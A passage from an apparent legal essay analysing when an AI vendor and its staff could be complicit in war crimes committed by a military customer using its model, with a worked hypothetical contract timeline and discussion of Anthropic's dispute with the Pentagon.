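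**Accepting the state's terms.** A vendor that accepts "all lawful uses" has not agreed to help with atrocities, because bombing civilians is unlawful. But it may have lost the right to object until a use is clearly illegal, and it depends on the customer to say what is legal. If the state pressured the vendor to accept the term, that might help its staff show that they did not have the purpose of aiding a crime, since people who resist a term and then give way probably did not want what it allows. The pressure would not help them show that they did not know about the crime.

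A developer legally ordered to supply the model would have only a limited defence at the ICC. The Rome Statute recognises duress only for threats of death or serious bodily harm, so the threat of losing a business does not count. A separate rule can excuse a person who obeyed a government order if they had a legal duty to obey it, they did not know it was unlawful, and it was not manifestly unlawful. An engineer who obeyed an order to keep a general model running could qualify, unless she knew that the air force was using the model to find families.

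Human rights due diligence requires a company to ask how its customer uses a product, but the Pentagon treated a question as a reason to distrust Anthropic. Its case against the company included a complaint that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of Claude during an active operation. An executive had made a comment to a software supplier, and the court record does not show whether the worry was legal, moral or technical. Amodei told the department that the company had no objection, and he said publicly that it had never objected to particular operations. That reassured the Pentagon, but a prosecutor in a future case could use a similar statement to argue that the vendor never tried to restrain its customer.

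**Approving exceptions.** A Pentagon official also said that Anthropic wanted the department to call it in real time for permission to go beyond one of its two limits. This would have given the company more control but more legal risk. An employee who approved an exception would have to know something about the operation, and if it was criminal, she would have helped with that particular crime.

The Pentagon had feared that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of an operation, and the company responded with evidence that it could not. The same evidence would help its staff against a charge of complicity, because they could not see a crime or stop it. A vendor that kept the ability to cut off a customer's access would be better placed to prevent atrocities, but law-abiding customers might consider that ability a security risk.

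In their brief, the human rights groups claim that Anthropic's technology has already enabled apparent war crimes in Iran. They argue that officers approve Claude's suggestions too quickly to check them, and that each such use breaks the law. This overstates the case for complicity, because failing to check a target is not in itself a war crime.

The brief's argument about President Trump's public threats is better, because a threat from the commander-in-chief is stronger evidence of what may follow than a newspaper's suspicions. On 7 April he said of Iran that "a whole civilization will die tonight", and the groups argue that knowingly supplying AI in such circumstances would enable crimes. But a ceasefire took effect within about a day, and Anthropic could not have switched off the models it had already delivered. A prosecutor would need to find something its staff did after the threat,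 such as delivering a new model, and connect it to a later crime.

### One contract, from sale to renewal

Suppose a vendor sells an air force a general-purpose model on 1 March 2027, adapts it for intelligence analysts and runs it on the vendor's own servers. From 1 May the air force uses the model to bomb one family home a day. The vendor's staff learn about this in stages.

The staff's growing certainty can be modelled with odds, the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by how many times likelier that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. At the time of the sale, the staff estimate a 2% chance that the air force will adopt a policy of bombing families, or odds of 1 to 49.

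On 1 July a newspaper reports that dozens of strikes have hit houses with no fighters inside. The air force calls them mistakes. If such a report is ten times more likely under a deliberate policy than without one, the odds of a policy rise from 1 to 49 to 10 to 49, a probability of 17%. On 1 October a human rights group sends a formal warning that names the product, lists 12 strikes and includes what looks like an order. If such a warning is 20 times more likely under a policy, the odds rise to 200 to 49, or 80%. On 1 December the vendor finishes a review of its logs and matches nine of the strikes to queries about when families would be at home without the fighter. If such a finding is 30 times more likely under a policy, the probability rises above 99%.

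| Date | Event | Chance of a deliberate policy | Standards that staff meet if they keep supplying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | Sale, after a check that found nothing unusual | 2% | None |
| 1 July | First reports of killings | 17% | Recklessness, if they have no good reason to continue; perhaps Dutch *dolus eventualis* |
| 1 October | Formal warning | 80% | Knowledge under customary law |
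| 1 December | Results of the log review | 99% | Also a knowing common-purpose contribution under the Rome Statute, and aiding on the broadest reading of "purpose" |
| 1 March 2028 | Renewal of the contract | 99% | The same, with better proof |

The numbers are invented, and no court calculates guilt this way. They also represent what a particular person believes, so an executive who honestly thinks the letter of 1 October is a forgery lacks the knowledge assumed in the table.

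The air force bombed 305 family homes before the renewal, 153 of them before the warning and 152 after it. Under the knowledge standard, the vendor's staff can be accomplices only to the attacks after the warning. Under the Rome Statute's stricter idea of knowledge, only the 91 attacks after the log review clearly count. The vendor was right to investigate the warning, but it should have suspended the analysts' accounts during the review, when the air force bombed the other 61 homes.

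The staff were already helping before the renewal, so their guilt doesn't depend on it. But the renewal gives the prosecutor a signed, dated document and makes it harder to argue that the service continued through inertia. It doesn't prove that anyone wanted the families dead. The evidence of purpose would be much stronger if the air force asked during the negotiations for a faster way to find families alone at home, and the vendor agreed to build it.

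The form of supply would change this timetable. If the model had run on a classified network, the vendor could not have reviewed the logs, so its staff might have stayed at 80%. In that case, only models or support delivered after 1 October would count against them. If the air force had downloaded open weights in March, the developer would have given no further help after learning of the bombing.

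### Who at the company would have the guilty mind?

A prosecutor must find a person who knew about the bombing and then helped with it. In this example, several people did only one of these. The researchers who trained the model two years earlier had never heard of the air force's policy. The analyst who reviewed the logs knew more than almost anyone, but she reported what she found and did nothing to keep the service running.

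The company's chief lawyer received the warning and read the review. Telling the chief executive that the bombing was probably deliberate would not help the air force. Drafting the contract renewal afterwards might help it, as might advising her on how to keep the contract out of the press.

The chief executive who reads the review and signs the renewal is the clearest suspect. If she sees only a note that the review "raised some concerns", the case against her is weaker, though her refusal to open the full report may be evidence of what she suspected. She could also be responsible as a civilian superior if she consciously disregarded clear information that her employees were committing crimes by helping the air force. The sales manager who negotiated the renewal is a suspect only if somebody told her about the review. Some legal systems might combine what these people knew to convict the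 company, but not to convict any of them individually.

If the vendor had engineers at the air base, one of them might have known by May. She could become an accomplice five months before anyone at head office did, even if she was the most junior person involved and had no say in the contract. Her duty of secrecy might explain why she told nobody, but it would not excuse her for continuing to work on the lists.
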